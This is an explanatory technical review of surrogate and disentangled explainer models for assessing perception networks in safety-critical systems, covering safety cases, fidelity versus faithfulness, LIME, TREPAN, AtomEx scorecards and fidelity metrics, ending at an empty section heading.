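# Surrogate and disentangled explainer models for checking learned perception in safety-critical systems

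## Why a second model is used to explain learned perception

Learned perception is the use of a trained neural network to turn data from cameras, lidar and other sensors into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Cars, aircraft and medical devices use such networks for tasks that programmers have not managed to write down as rules. The network computes its answer from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave that answer. Engineers therefore build a second model, called an explainer, to explain or check the first, called the target network. Some explainers are surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to reproduce the target network's outputs. Others are disentangled representations, which describe an image by a short list of numbers, each tied to one property of the scene, such as rain or the position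 of an object. The value of either kind depends on what engineers can justifiably conclude about the target network from findings about the explainer.

### From camera frame to stop sign

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, follows a road-sign detection network from its requirements to its tests. A video camera supplies each frame, and a pre-processing step evens out the light, removes sensor noise and may reject a frame that is too dark. For each object it detects, the network then outputs four numbers that fix the corners of a box, and a label from a list of sign types. Other software combines these detections across successive frames and with other sources of information, and a decision component determines whether to brake.

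Engineers derive the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's. They start with the number of missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles, then account for how many frames the camera records of each sign and how much road the car needs to stop comfortably. In Hawkins's example, the network must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The requirements limit false detections too, because a car that stops unnecessarily could be hit from behind.

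Pedestrian detectors have requirements of the same form. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system for a simulator, in which radar finds an object ahead and a network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. They required 93% accuracy within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. An accuracy score counts missing a pedestrian and braking for a "ghost" as equal errors, but their hazard analysis distinguishes them, because the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract braking for a ghost.

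### Why a good test score leaves doubt

Assessors of ordinary software compare a component with its specification. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the main functional safety standard for road vehicles assumes that this specification is complete. Rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian", so engineers train the component on examples. A training set is a poor replacement for a specification because it contains a finite list of cases, not every case the specification would cover. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes this problem as a semantic gap, meaning that people's intentions for the system are more varied than anything they have written down.

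Another difficulty is that the data may contain too few images of rare conditions. Hawkins lists six conditions under which the sign detector must maintain its performance: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 kinds of sign. The data set has only about 52,000 images. Many of the combinations never occur, such as strong glare in thick fog, but the data did have too few images of heavy rain, so the use case adds synthetic ones.

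Sparse test coverage like this also distorts the measured failure rate. The failure rate on the road is the sum, over all possible inputs *i*, of *p(i)* × *e(i)*, where *p(i)* is the probability of meeting that input and *e(i)* is 1 if the network violates its requirement there and 0 otherwise. A test instead averages *e* equally over whichever images the testers collected. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in dry weather and 40% in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 1% of the test images, the measured miss rate is 1.4%. On a route where it rains heavily a fifth of the time, the true rate is 8.8%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concludes that nobody can fully characterise *p* for a task as open as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation that rests on assumptions about the world.

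Even a perfectly representative test would not show how the network arrives at its answers. The standard comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture. Image classifiers have also relied on incidental cues. One recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each one.

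Testing seldom exposes such a shortcut, because developers usually draw the test images from the same source as the training images, and the misleading cue is in both. The score falls only after the system moves to a new hospital or country. A model can also inherit a shortcut from the model it is built on. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that its scientists found such shortcuts in widely used image models that other developers build on, and that common benchmarks did not reveal them.

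### Where the doubt has to be settled

These doubts must be answered in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the narrower claims supporting it, and a *solution* is a reference to a piece of evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

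For the sign detector, a top goal might read "the detector finds stop signs reliably enough for the car to stop safely". A strategy splits it into a goal about average performance and a goal about performance in bad weather, and a test report supports each one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies GSN to SimLingo, an AI system that drives from camera images. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true, and according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), some teams draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

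Weak points in a safety case tend to lie between its levels. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed that vehicle makers state safety requirements for the whole car, while safety cases for perception deal with the performance of one component, and no argument connects the two. Using an explainer creates a similar gap at a lower level, between the explainer and the network. Suppose the explainer is a decision tree, and the evidence for a goal about the network is "the decision tree never misses a stop sign within 40 metres". The argument then also needs separate evidence that what holds for the tree holds for the network.

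### A tree that imitates and a representation that separates

Suppose an engineer has a record of the main object's colour and size and the amount of rain in every test frame. The engineer runs the sign detector on all the frames and fits a small decision tree to reproduce its outputs from these records. The tree might predict "stop sign" when there is a large red patch and the rain is not heavy, and "no stop sign" otherwise. The tree is a surrogate for the detector. It is global if fitted over the whole range of frames, and local if fitted only to small variations of a single frame.

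*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews a real case. Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined, to predict from a description of the surroundings how well a camera-based detector would score. They then computed how much each item in the description contributed to the prediction. Like the small tree above, their surrogate takes no pixels as input, which makes it readable but limits what it can reveal. If the detector fails on signs with stickers and nobody recorded stickers, the surrogate can only attribute the failures to some recorded condition that happens to accompany them.

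To build a disentangled representation, a model compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The representation is disentangled if each latent variable responds to only one factor, a property of the scene that can vary independently. For the road-sign images, one variable would track rain, another brightness and a third the position of the sign. An engineer could then increase only the rain, feed the resulting images to the detector and note where detection fails.

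Hawkins's use case contains a hand-made version of this experiment. Testers add increasing amounts of haze to images, and the chosen network keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. Haze is easy to simulate, but rain and glare are harder, so the use case relies on generative AI for those. A learned representation is meant to provide a separate control for each factor, but if the rain variable also darkens the picture, testers can't tell whether rain or darkness made the detector fail. A representation fitted only to images also contains no information about the detector, which has to come from the experiment.

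Both kinds of explainer need a vocabulary, whose items are usually called *concepts*. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "red", "octagonal" or "close to cyclist", that a model learns to recognise. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) worked on requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". An object detector has no output for eyes, so Schwalbe attached a small linear model to one of the detector's inner layers and trained it on a few labelled images to mark where the eyes are. If the linear model succeeds, the layer carries information about eyes, but the detector may not use that information.

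### Fidelity, faithfulness and correctness

Three properties of a surrogate are easily confused. *Fidelity* is how closely its outputs agree with the target network's on a stated set of inputs. *Correctness* is how closely its outputs agree with the truth. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation identifies what causes the target network's output.

Suppose a frame contains a red advertising board and no stop sign, but the network outputs "stop sign". The surrogate tree gives the same output, based on a large red patch and light rain. Although the output is wrong, the tree has succeeded as an explainer because it reproduces the network's mistake. A surrogate that corrected the mistake would detect signs more accurately, but it would explain the network less well because it would hide an error that somebody needs to find.

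An overall fidelity figure cannot tell these cases apart. Imagine 1,000 frames on which the network is right 950 times, and two trees that each agree with it on 980:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the network | 980 | 980 |
| Reproduces the network's mistakes | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Agrees with the truth | 930 | 970 |

Both trees have a fidelity of 98%, but tree B does not reveal two fifths of the faults. Anyone who chose between the trees by their accuracy on road signs would pick tree B.

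A surrogate can match a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network produces them. Suppose the network responds to white lettering on a dark ground, and every large red object in the test frames, including the advertising board, carries white lettering. A tree that splits on redness then agrees with the network only because the two properties occur together. If the lettering is painted out, the tree still gives "stop sign" but the network no longer does. Only an intervention like this, or frames in which one property appears without the other, can show the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same point about explainers scored on how well they reconstruct their target: a good reconstruction, like a correct answer from Hans, leaves open how the answer came about. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that it is hard to quantify how faithfully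 a surrogate represents its parent model, and that a feature an explainer ranks as important need not be a cause, since one can often change it without changing the output.

### Four jobs, four standards

Engineers use explainers to find faults, trace behaviour to a specification, stand in for the network in a proof, and monitor the network in operation. A level of fidelity that is enough for one of these uses may be useless for another.

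**Finding faults** requires less accuracy from the surrogate than its other uses do. If the tree suggests that the detector fails on distant signs in heavy rain, a tester can check by running the detector on such frames. A false lead wastes some test time. Borg and colleagues mention earlier work on a pedestrian detection system in which surrogates helped a search program find critical scenarios with few simulations. However, a tester cannot conclude from a mediocre surrogate that the detector has no faults where the surrogate shows none. Delzer and Bender warn that SpRAy, a tool that groups images by the apparent reason for the network's decision, struggled when very few images lacked the misleading cue, and those are the images that reveal the network's reliance on it.

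Tracing behaviour to a specification means showing that the network follows a stated rule. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) gives the example that every head must belong to a person. An auditor who wants to know whether the detector follows such a rule in its own processing, and not just in its outputs on the test images, needs a faithful surrogate. High fidelity is not enough, because a surrogate may follow the rule while the network reaches the same outputs by a shortcut.

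A surrogate can stand in for the network in a proof only if it is guaranteed to stay close to the network for every input in a stated region, not just on average. Let *f* be the network's confidence that a stop sign is present and *g* the surrogate's, and suppose the car reacts when confidence reaches 0.5. If *f* and *g* never differ by more than 0.1 in the region, proving that *g* stays at or above 0.6 there also proves that *f* stays at or above 0.5. If they differ by less than 0.1 in 99.9% of sampled frames, we can conclude nothing about the remaining frames, which may include the dangerous one. Kuznietsov and colleagues list the lack of formal safety guarantees among the drawbacks of surrogates. A surrogate with a proven error bound supports much stronger claims than the ones they review.

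**Monitoring in operation** reverses the usual preference for the explainer that copies the network most closely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) presents monitors as a response to the missing specification, because nobody can say in advance where the network stops working. A second mechanism therefore checks the network's inputs or outputs while the car drives. A monitor that compared the network with a perfect copy would never raise an alarm, because the copy would repeat every mistake. The explainer has to agree with the network when the network is right and disagree when it is wrong, so Tree B is the better monitor and Tree A is useless for this purpose. Unnecessary disagreement also causes false alarms. Borg and colleagues require their network to process at least ten frames per second, and at that rate a monitor that wrongly disagrees in 1% of frames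 produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

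## Fitting a simple model to a perception network

Before fitting a surrogate to the road-sign detector, an engineer must choose which output to imitate, which variables the surrogate can use, which family of simple models to search, which inputs to fit it on, and how heavily to penalise complexity. These choices determine what the engineer can learn about the detector from the surrogate. The fitting is then mostly routine calculation.

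### The objective and the choices behind it

One small model cannot reproduce all of the detector's boxes and labels, so engineers usually reduce them to a single quantity, such as the detector's confidence that a stop sign is present, or to a yes or no. A yes-or-no target treats a confidence of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99, so the surrogate cannot show that the detector nearly missed a sign. Fitting to the confidence keeps that information, but the fit then also depends on differences in confidence that never change the decision.

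Let *f(x)* be the network's output for an input *x*, and *g(x)* the surrogate's. A common way to fit the surrogate is to look for the *g*, within the chosen family, that minimises

the sum over all *x* of *w(x)* × (*f(x)* − *g(x)*)², plus *λ* × *Ω(g)*.

The sum measures disagreement, and the weight *w(x)* sets how much each input counts. *Ω(g)* measures complexity, for example as the number of splits in a tree, and *λ* sets the penalty for each unit of it. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) gives a general version that allows any measure of disagreement. The formula does not include the true label, so a surrogate fits better if it copies the network's mistakes.

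Suppose a tree with 3 splits disagrees with the detector on 4% of frames, and a tree with 12 splits disagrees on 2.5%. Adding a penalty of 0.001 per split to the disagreement rate gives totals of 0.043 and 0.037, so the larger tree has the lower total. With a penalty of 0.002 per split, the totals are 0.046 and 0.049, and the smaller tree has the lower total. The right penalty depends on how large a tree its readers can follow, so the data do not determine it. Some methods set a maximum tree size instead.

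The sample of inputs can be as large as the engineer likes because the network supplies the labels, but the sample's composition still matters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single model fitted to a mixed population follows the largest group. If 1% of the frames show heavy rain, a surrogate can misrepresent the detector on every one of those frames and lose only one percentage point of fidelity. The engineer can give the rainy frames more weight, fit a separate surrogate to them, or fit a local surrogate to variations of a single frame.

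### Why pixels make a poor vocabulary

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A decision tree fitted to them might first test whether the red value of one pixel, which shows part of a road sign, is above 130. After the car moves a metre, that pixel shows sky, so the result of the test changes even though the detector still finds the sign. A linear model has the same problem because it gives each pixel one fixed weight for all images. A tree could compensate with separate branches for every position, size and lighting of the sign, but it would then be too large to read.

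Surrogates take units larger than single pixels as inputs. Within a single frame the sign stays in one place, so a linear model could give each pixel a meaningful weight, but estimating that many weights takes at least as many altered copies of the frame, and changing one pixel hardly affects the output. For a single image, the larger units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and for lidar data they are clusters of nearby points. A global surrogate needs units that recur from image to image, such as wheels or windows, unless its inputs come from a recorded description of the scene, as they did for the sign detector's small tree.

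### LIME on one camera frame

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a local surrogate to any classifier. An engineer could use LIME to investigate why the detector gives a confidence of 0.90 for a stop sign in a particular frame.

A segmentation program first divides the frame into patches, known as superpixels. A real frame yields dozens, but let this one have three: the sign's red face, its white lettering and its post. LIME then switches patches off at random, with even odds for each, by painting them black or in their average colour. It runs the network on every altered picture and records the confidence. With three patches there are only eight possible pictures:

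| Patches left visible | Network's confidence | Weight in the fit | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Lettering and post | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Red face and post | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Red face and lettering | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Red face only | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Lettering only | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Post only | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

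Pictures closer to the original get more weight in the fit. In the standard version that Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez describe, LIME represents each picture as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per patch, and measures its cosine distance *D* from the row of all ones. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), and they set *σ* to 0.25. With *k* of three patches visible, *D* is 1 − √(*k*/3), which gives the weights in the table.

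The last step is the weighted linear fit. LIME normally uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but this example omits the penalty. The fitted coefficients are 0.48 for the red face, 0.58 for the lettering and 0.02 for the post. The engineer can tell from these that the detector's confidence in this frame depends on the face and the lettering, and hardly at all on the post.

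The last column also shows where the linear form fails. With only the post visible, the surrogate predicts a confidence of −0.16, which is impossible. Hiding the lettering lowers the detector's confidence by 0.60 when the red face is visible but by only 0.38 when it is hidden, and a sum of fixed coefficients cannot represent that difference. The error counts for little in the fit because pictures with two patches missing have so little weight.

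The altered pictures are further from the original frame than the word "local" implies. If a frame has 50 patches and each is switched off with even odds, a typical altered picture has lost 25 of them. A set of 1,000 such pictures, the number Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez use, will almost certainly include none with fewer than ten patches missing. The coefficients therefore describe how the network responds to half-erased images, which a working camera would not produce. The explanation also depends on where the segmentation program draws the patches. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez found that JPEG compression could change the explanation drastically while the network's top two classes stayed the same.

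### From image patches to lidar points

A lidar sensor measures where its laser pulses hit a surface and outputs a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions. Tan and Kotthaus (2021) adapted LIME to point clouds in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*. They chose cluster centres as far apart as possible, then grouped the points around them with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. These clusters replace the image patches.

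Tan and Kotthaus switch a cluster off by deleting its points. Setting their coordinates to zero, as one might blacken pixels in an image, would move the whole cluster to the origin and create a new object there. Deletion works with their target network, PointNet, which accepts any number of points because it computes features for each one separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. They fit a weighted linear model to the network's score for the class it predicted.

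They tested the method on 1,000 objects of 1,024 points each, with 128 clusters and 1,000 altered clouds per object. The explanation got worse when they treated every point as its own cluster, and they suspect that 1,000 altered clouds were too few to fit 1,024 coefficients. Larger clusters need fewer altered clouds, but one cluster can mix points that raise the score with points that lower it, so their effects cancel out.

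The surrogates fitted the network only loosely, with a weighted R² of 0.35, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in its score on the altered clouds. Even so, the coefficients identified points that mattered. The network's score dropped quickly when Tan and Kotthaus deleted the points with the most positive coefficients, and tended to rise when they deleted those with negative ones. KernelSHAP, a variant of LIME that differs only in how it weights the samples, failed this test. It gives high weight to samples with only one cluster left, and Tan and Kotthaus argue that such fragments have lost the object's overall shape.

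The explanations also suggested reasons for some errors. In some misclassified bathtubs, the points with the most positive coefficients for the wrong class were on the tap. Tan and Kotthaus believe that few bathtubs in the training data had taps. An engineer could check this by counting the training bathtubs with taps.

All these objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of isolated, computer-drawn shapes. A road scan has a background and shows only the side of an object that faces the sensor. If a pedestrian's legs were really absent, many of the laser pulses would hit the road or a wall behind them, whereas deleting the points leaves a hole. A surrogate fitted to scans with deleted points would partly describe how the network responds to holes.

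### Trees that imitate a whole network

A LIME explanation covers one input, but an engineer who wants to know how a detector behaves along a whole route needs a global surrogate. Global surrogates are older than LIME. Early methods searched for logical rules that matched a network's behaviour. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) proposed learning the rules from examples instead, because a trained network can label as many new examples as needed.

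*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) applied this to decision trees with an algorithm called TREPAN. An ordinary tree-growing program chooses its lowest splits using only a few examples, because each earlier split divides the training data. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current split and has the network classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split.

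TREPAN first expands the leaf with the greatest potential to increase the tree's fidelity to the network. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. For example, a leaf that 5% of examples reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf that 20% reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.020. It stops splitting a leaf when nearly all the examples there belong to one class. The user also sets a limit on the tree's size, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

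A TREPAN split can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of large red patch, white lettering and eight corners". A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five splits to express the same rule, and 12,870 end points to express "at least 8 of 15 conditions".

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets without images, including heart disease and votes in the US Congress. The trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. On the heart data, the TREPAN tree was right 81.8% of the time, an ordinary tree grown directly from the data 71.0%, and the network 84.5%. But these networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and their inputs were 13 to 64 predefined features. A perception network takes pixels as input, so its engineers have to find the features first.

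The generated examples have a weakness too, because TREPAN ignores how features occur together. It picks each feature's value separately, except where the path restricts it. If the features describe road scenes, it could generate a scene with heavy rain under a cloudless sky and then choose a split to fit the network's answer to that scene.

Even at 95.9% fidelity, the tree and the network disagree on about one example in 24. Finding the smallest tree that never disagrees with a model can be very hard, even when the model is itself a collection of small trees that vote. A logical formula made of *k* clauses that must all be true can be turned into such a collection, with one small tree per clause that votes yes when the clause is true, and *k* − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority is then yes only if all *k* clauses are true. The smallest equivalent tree is a single "no" exactly when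 no assignment of values makes the formula true, so a fast general method for finding the smallest tree would also quickly decide whether such formulas can be true. That problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case of it efficiently.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that many related tasks are NP-hard in general, including training size-limited models exactly. Modern solvers still handle many practical cases. Most tree-growing programs avoid the difficulty by picking one good split at a time, which doesn't guarantee the best tree of a given size. A poor fit therefore doesn't show that every small tree would fit badly, because the program may have missed a better one.

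A surrogate that takes a scene description as input may be unable to match the detector exactly, because the detector can give different outputs for two frames with identical descriptions.

### AtomEx: a scorecard for a vision transformer

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) builds a global surrogate for images and takes its vocabulary from the target network. The main target is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each square by a list of 768 numbers, called a token. Successive layers update each token with information from the others. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. AtomEx explains one class at a time by imitating a yes-or-no output, such as whether the network ranks "school bus" first.

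The method leaves the network unchanged and reads its tokens just before the last layer. Running the network on 16 slightly shifted copies of the picture produces a grid of 56 by 56 tokens. AtomEx compares each token with 20 *prototypes*, which are also lists of 768 numbers, and assigns it to the most similar one. Tokens with the same prototype form a group, which might cover all the wheels in a picture. The prototypes are the same for every picture, so the groups recur across pictures. Ten of the groups are inputs to the surrogate, and the other ten contain the parts of the picture that the explanation ignores.

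To learn useful prototypes, the researchers train them together with a surrogate, a small convolutional network trained to reproduce the target's yes-or-no output. The surrogate receives only the maps of the ten groups, so all its information about the class must come from them. Each group has a positive or negative sign. The surrogate is monotone, so enlarging a positive group while the others stay the same never lowers its score. The training objective follows the general form given earlier, with disagreement plus 0.05 times a measure of how long and ragged the groups' boundaries are. On the three main test classes, this penalty cut the area the groups cover from 52% of the picture to 20%, while fidelity stayed at about 99%.

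The researchers then hold the groups fixed and replace the convolutional surrogate with a scorecard. A group earns a whole number of points if it covers more than a set share of the picture, and the output is yes if the total reaches a required score. The main version counts only positive groups. They also tried training the hard thresholds directly, but the groups then grew larger and less specific.

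The card for "school bus" requires 5 points. Its groups correspond roughly to roof signs and lights, rows of windows and yellow panels, worth 4 points each, and to wheels, dark glass and the road under the bus, worth 2 each. The researchers named the groups after looking at them. In their example, a school bus earns 14 points. An ambulance earns only 2, for its wheels, because its dark glass covers too little of the picture. Wheels and dark glass are common on other vehicles, but together they earn only 4 points, which is not enough.

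Tredowicz and colleagues report *balanced fidelity*, the average of the agreement rate on pictures the target network accepts and the agreement rate on pictures it rejects. Over twenty randomly chosen classes, the cards reach 98.4% and the convolutional surrogates 98.9%. Of the 60 cards, 58 use four to six groups.

Most of the rejected pictures in this test are easy because they show something unrelated to the class. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with the five classes that the target network's final layer represents most similarly to the class being tested. For the school bus, these include the trolleybus, the minibus and the cab.

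| Balanced fidelity | Convolutional surrogate, ordinary test | Scorecard, ordinary test | Convolutional surrogate, five nearest classes | Scorecard, five nearest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty random classes | 98.9% | 98.4% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Beagle | 99.2% | 98.6% | 66.5% | 57.8% |
| School bus | 98.9% | 99.6% | 84.7% | 81.4% |

The drops to 67% for the beagle and 85% for the school bus, reported in the paper's main text, are both for the convolutional surrogate. The scorecards, which are the actual explanation, do worse. When the target network rejects a picture from the classes nearest to the beagle, the beagle scorecard also rejects it only 16% of the time. One school-bus scorecard gives a fire engine 8 points for its windows, dark glass and wheels, and accepts it although the target network does not. Similar objects are the important cases for a road-sign detector, because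 an engineer needs to know how it distinguishes a stop sign from other red signs.

Part of the weakness is that a card that only adds points cannot count anything against a class. Allowing the beagle card to subtract points as well raises its agreement on those rejected pictures from 16% to 31%. A decision tree with six splits on the same group areas can also test whether a group is absent. Across the twenty classes, it correctly rejects 72% of the similar pictures, compared with 62% for the cards, but it is less faithful on the ordinary test.

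Equally good surrogates can also give different explanations. Vidal and Ferry discuss the *Rashomon effect*, in which models that perform almost equally well rely on different features. Tredowicz and colleagues trained each surrogate three times from different random starting points. The three beagle surrogates all had a balanced fidelity of about 99%, but one had a muzzle group that another lacked. An engineer who found "muzzle" on a card could not conclude from the surrogate's fidelity that the target network treats the muzzle as a separate part.

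In a user study, thirty people reviewed three cards with solved examples and then predicted the target network's answers for 24 new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly. On the three photographs where the card and the network disagreed, they matched the network only 30% of the time, so they tended to repeat the card's errors.

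Tredowicz and colleagues state that their results do not show that AtomEx recovers the network's causal mechanism. They tested this by editing pictures. Replacing the pixels of a positive group lowered the target network's preference for the class about twice as much as replacing an area of the same shape elsewhere, so on average the groups mark evidence that the network uses. The cards were much worse at predicting when such an edit would change the decision. When removing a group changed the target network's answer, the card's answer also changed in only 2.4% of cases for the beagle and 10.1% for the school bus. Pasting part of a bus into another picture changed the school-bus card's answer 14.1% of the time and the target network's only 0.2% of the time.

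The researchers found a similar mismatch in medical networks. They fitted surrogates to four networks that screen ultrasound videos of newborns for heart defects. Agreement was 87% to 94% on the test recordings, but fell to 72% to 91% on recordings that came partly from a newer source. Most of the surrogates had groups that marked colour Doppler, an overlay that shows blood flow, and treated it as a sign of a defect. Blacking out the colour changed the output of all four networks, but only one changed in the direction its surrogate implied. Swapping red and blue, which reverses the apparent direction of the flow, moved all four networks towards reporting a defect. The networks therefore respond to which colours are present, but the card records only how much of the picture the group covers.

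## Measuring how well a surrogate matches the network

A fidelity score depends on the formula that compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's, and on the evaluation distribution, the population of inputs used for the comparison. Changing either can turn a good score into a poor one, even though both models stay the same.

### Formulas for agreement

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*:

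agreement rate = inputs on which both models reach the same decision / all inputs.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes the agreement rate on a particular set of examples, which can be calculated exactly, from the probability of agreement on a new input from a stated distribution, which a finite sample can only estimate. Safety claims are about frames the car has not yet encountered, so they need the probability.

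A high agreement rate is easy to reach when one answer dominates. If the network reports a stop sign in 2% of frames, a surrogate that always answers "no stop sign" agrees with it 98% of the time. *Balanced agreement*, the measure that AtomEx's researchers call balanced fidelity, gives both answers equal weight:

balanced agreement = ½ × (agreement where the network says yes + agreement where it says no).

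The constant surrogate now scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%. The drawback is that half of the score depends on the rarer answer. Tredowicz and colleagues point out that the target network in the AtomEx test accepted only 56 pictures as school buses, so each one changed the balanced score by 0.89 percentage points.

If the outputs are confidences, an engineer can compare the numbers themselves. With *f* and *g* as before, the *squared disagreement* is

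*D(g, f)* = average of (*g(x)* − *f(x)*)².

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, interprets this number as extra forecasting error. If the network's confidence were the true probability of a stop sign, a forecaster who used the surrogate's confidence instead would have an expected squared error exactly (*g(x)* − *f(x)*)² higher.

Whether a given *D* is small depends on how much the network's confidence varies. *R²* takes this into account:

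*R²* = 1 − *D(g, f)* / variance of *f(x)*.

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the network's average confidence. A worse surrogate has a negative *R²*. Burger's *Target-Model Skill* allows any reference predictor *r* in place of the average:

skill = 1 − *D(g, f)* / *D(r, f)*.

If *r* is the network's average confidence on the evaluation inputs, the skill equals *R²*. If *r* is a crude rule such as "a large red patch means a stop sign", the skill measures how much a more elaborate surrogate improves on that rule.

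These measures can differ even on a small example. The LIME surrogate for one stop-sign frame predicted the detector's confidence for eight versions of that frame. If a confidence of 0.5 or more counts as "stop sign", the two models give the same label for all eight versions, so the agreement rate is 100%. *R²* is 0.91 when the versions are weighted equally, but rises to 0.99 with LIME's own weights because the two versions with errors of about 0.2 then have almost no weight.

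### How the choice of inputs changes the score

Burger measured how much a local surrogate's score depends on where it is tested. The surrogates approximated a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Burger chose 50 places where the network was nearly evenly split between the two classes, with a confidence between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each place, Burger drew 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic surrogate to them (a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1), then scored the surrogate on another 4,500 points.

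| Distance from the explained point | Share of the test points | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Close to the explained point, where a local explanation is supposed to hold, the disagreement is twice the overall figure. A squared disagreement of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical confidence gap of 0.33. The overall figure averages the three regional figures, weighted by their shares of the test points, so the innermost region contributes only about 9% of it.

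The data are synthetic, and Burger chose places on the network's decision boundary, where it is hard for a linear surrogate to match the network. The gap could be much smaller or larger for a camera network. The weighting problem also applies there, and it gets worse as the number of features grows. With ten features instead of two, the same sampling method would put fewer than one point in 100 million within 0.3 of the centre.

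The sampled inputs may also be impossible. Burger tested this on tabular US census data by adding random noise to five numbers for each of 250 people, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Of the resulting records, 72.86% broke a physical constraint, mostly because a gain or loss was negative. If both start at zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved correlations between the features did no better, at 73.20%. Drawing from each person's 150 most similar real records produced no impossible ones.

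LIME's own sampler did better on a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of the records it generated were impossible, but a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of the generated records, compared with 10.1% of real ones.

Testers sometimes want impossible inputs, for instance to test a network's robustness. In other cases, such inputs cause the same problem as LIME's partly erased images and lidar scans with holes.

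The drop in AtomEx's agreement with the network on vehicles that resemble a school bus also came from the choice of test inputs, since the surrogate had not changed.

All of these scores are averages, so a surrogate can score well despite large errors on a few inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe the other extreme, in which the surrogate must give the same output as the network at every point of a domain. An intermediate option is to estimate the lowest fidelity in a region. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) does this by querying the network at points in nested boxes around an input, and gives a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate.

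### A bound on the network's unsafe rate

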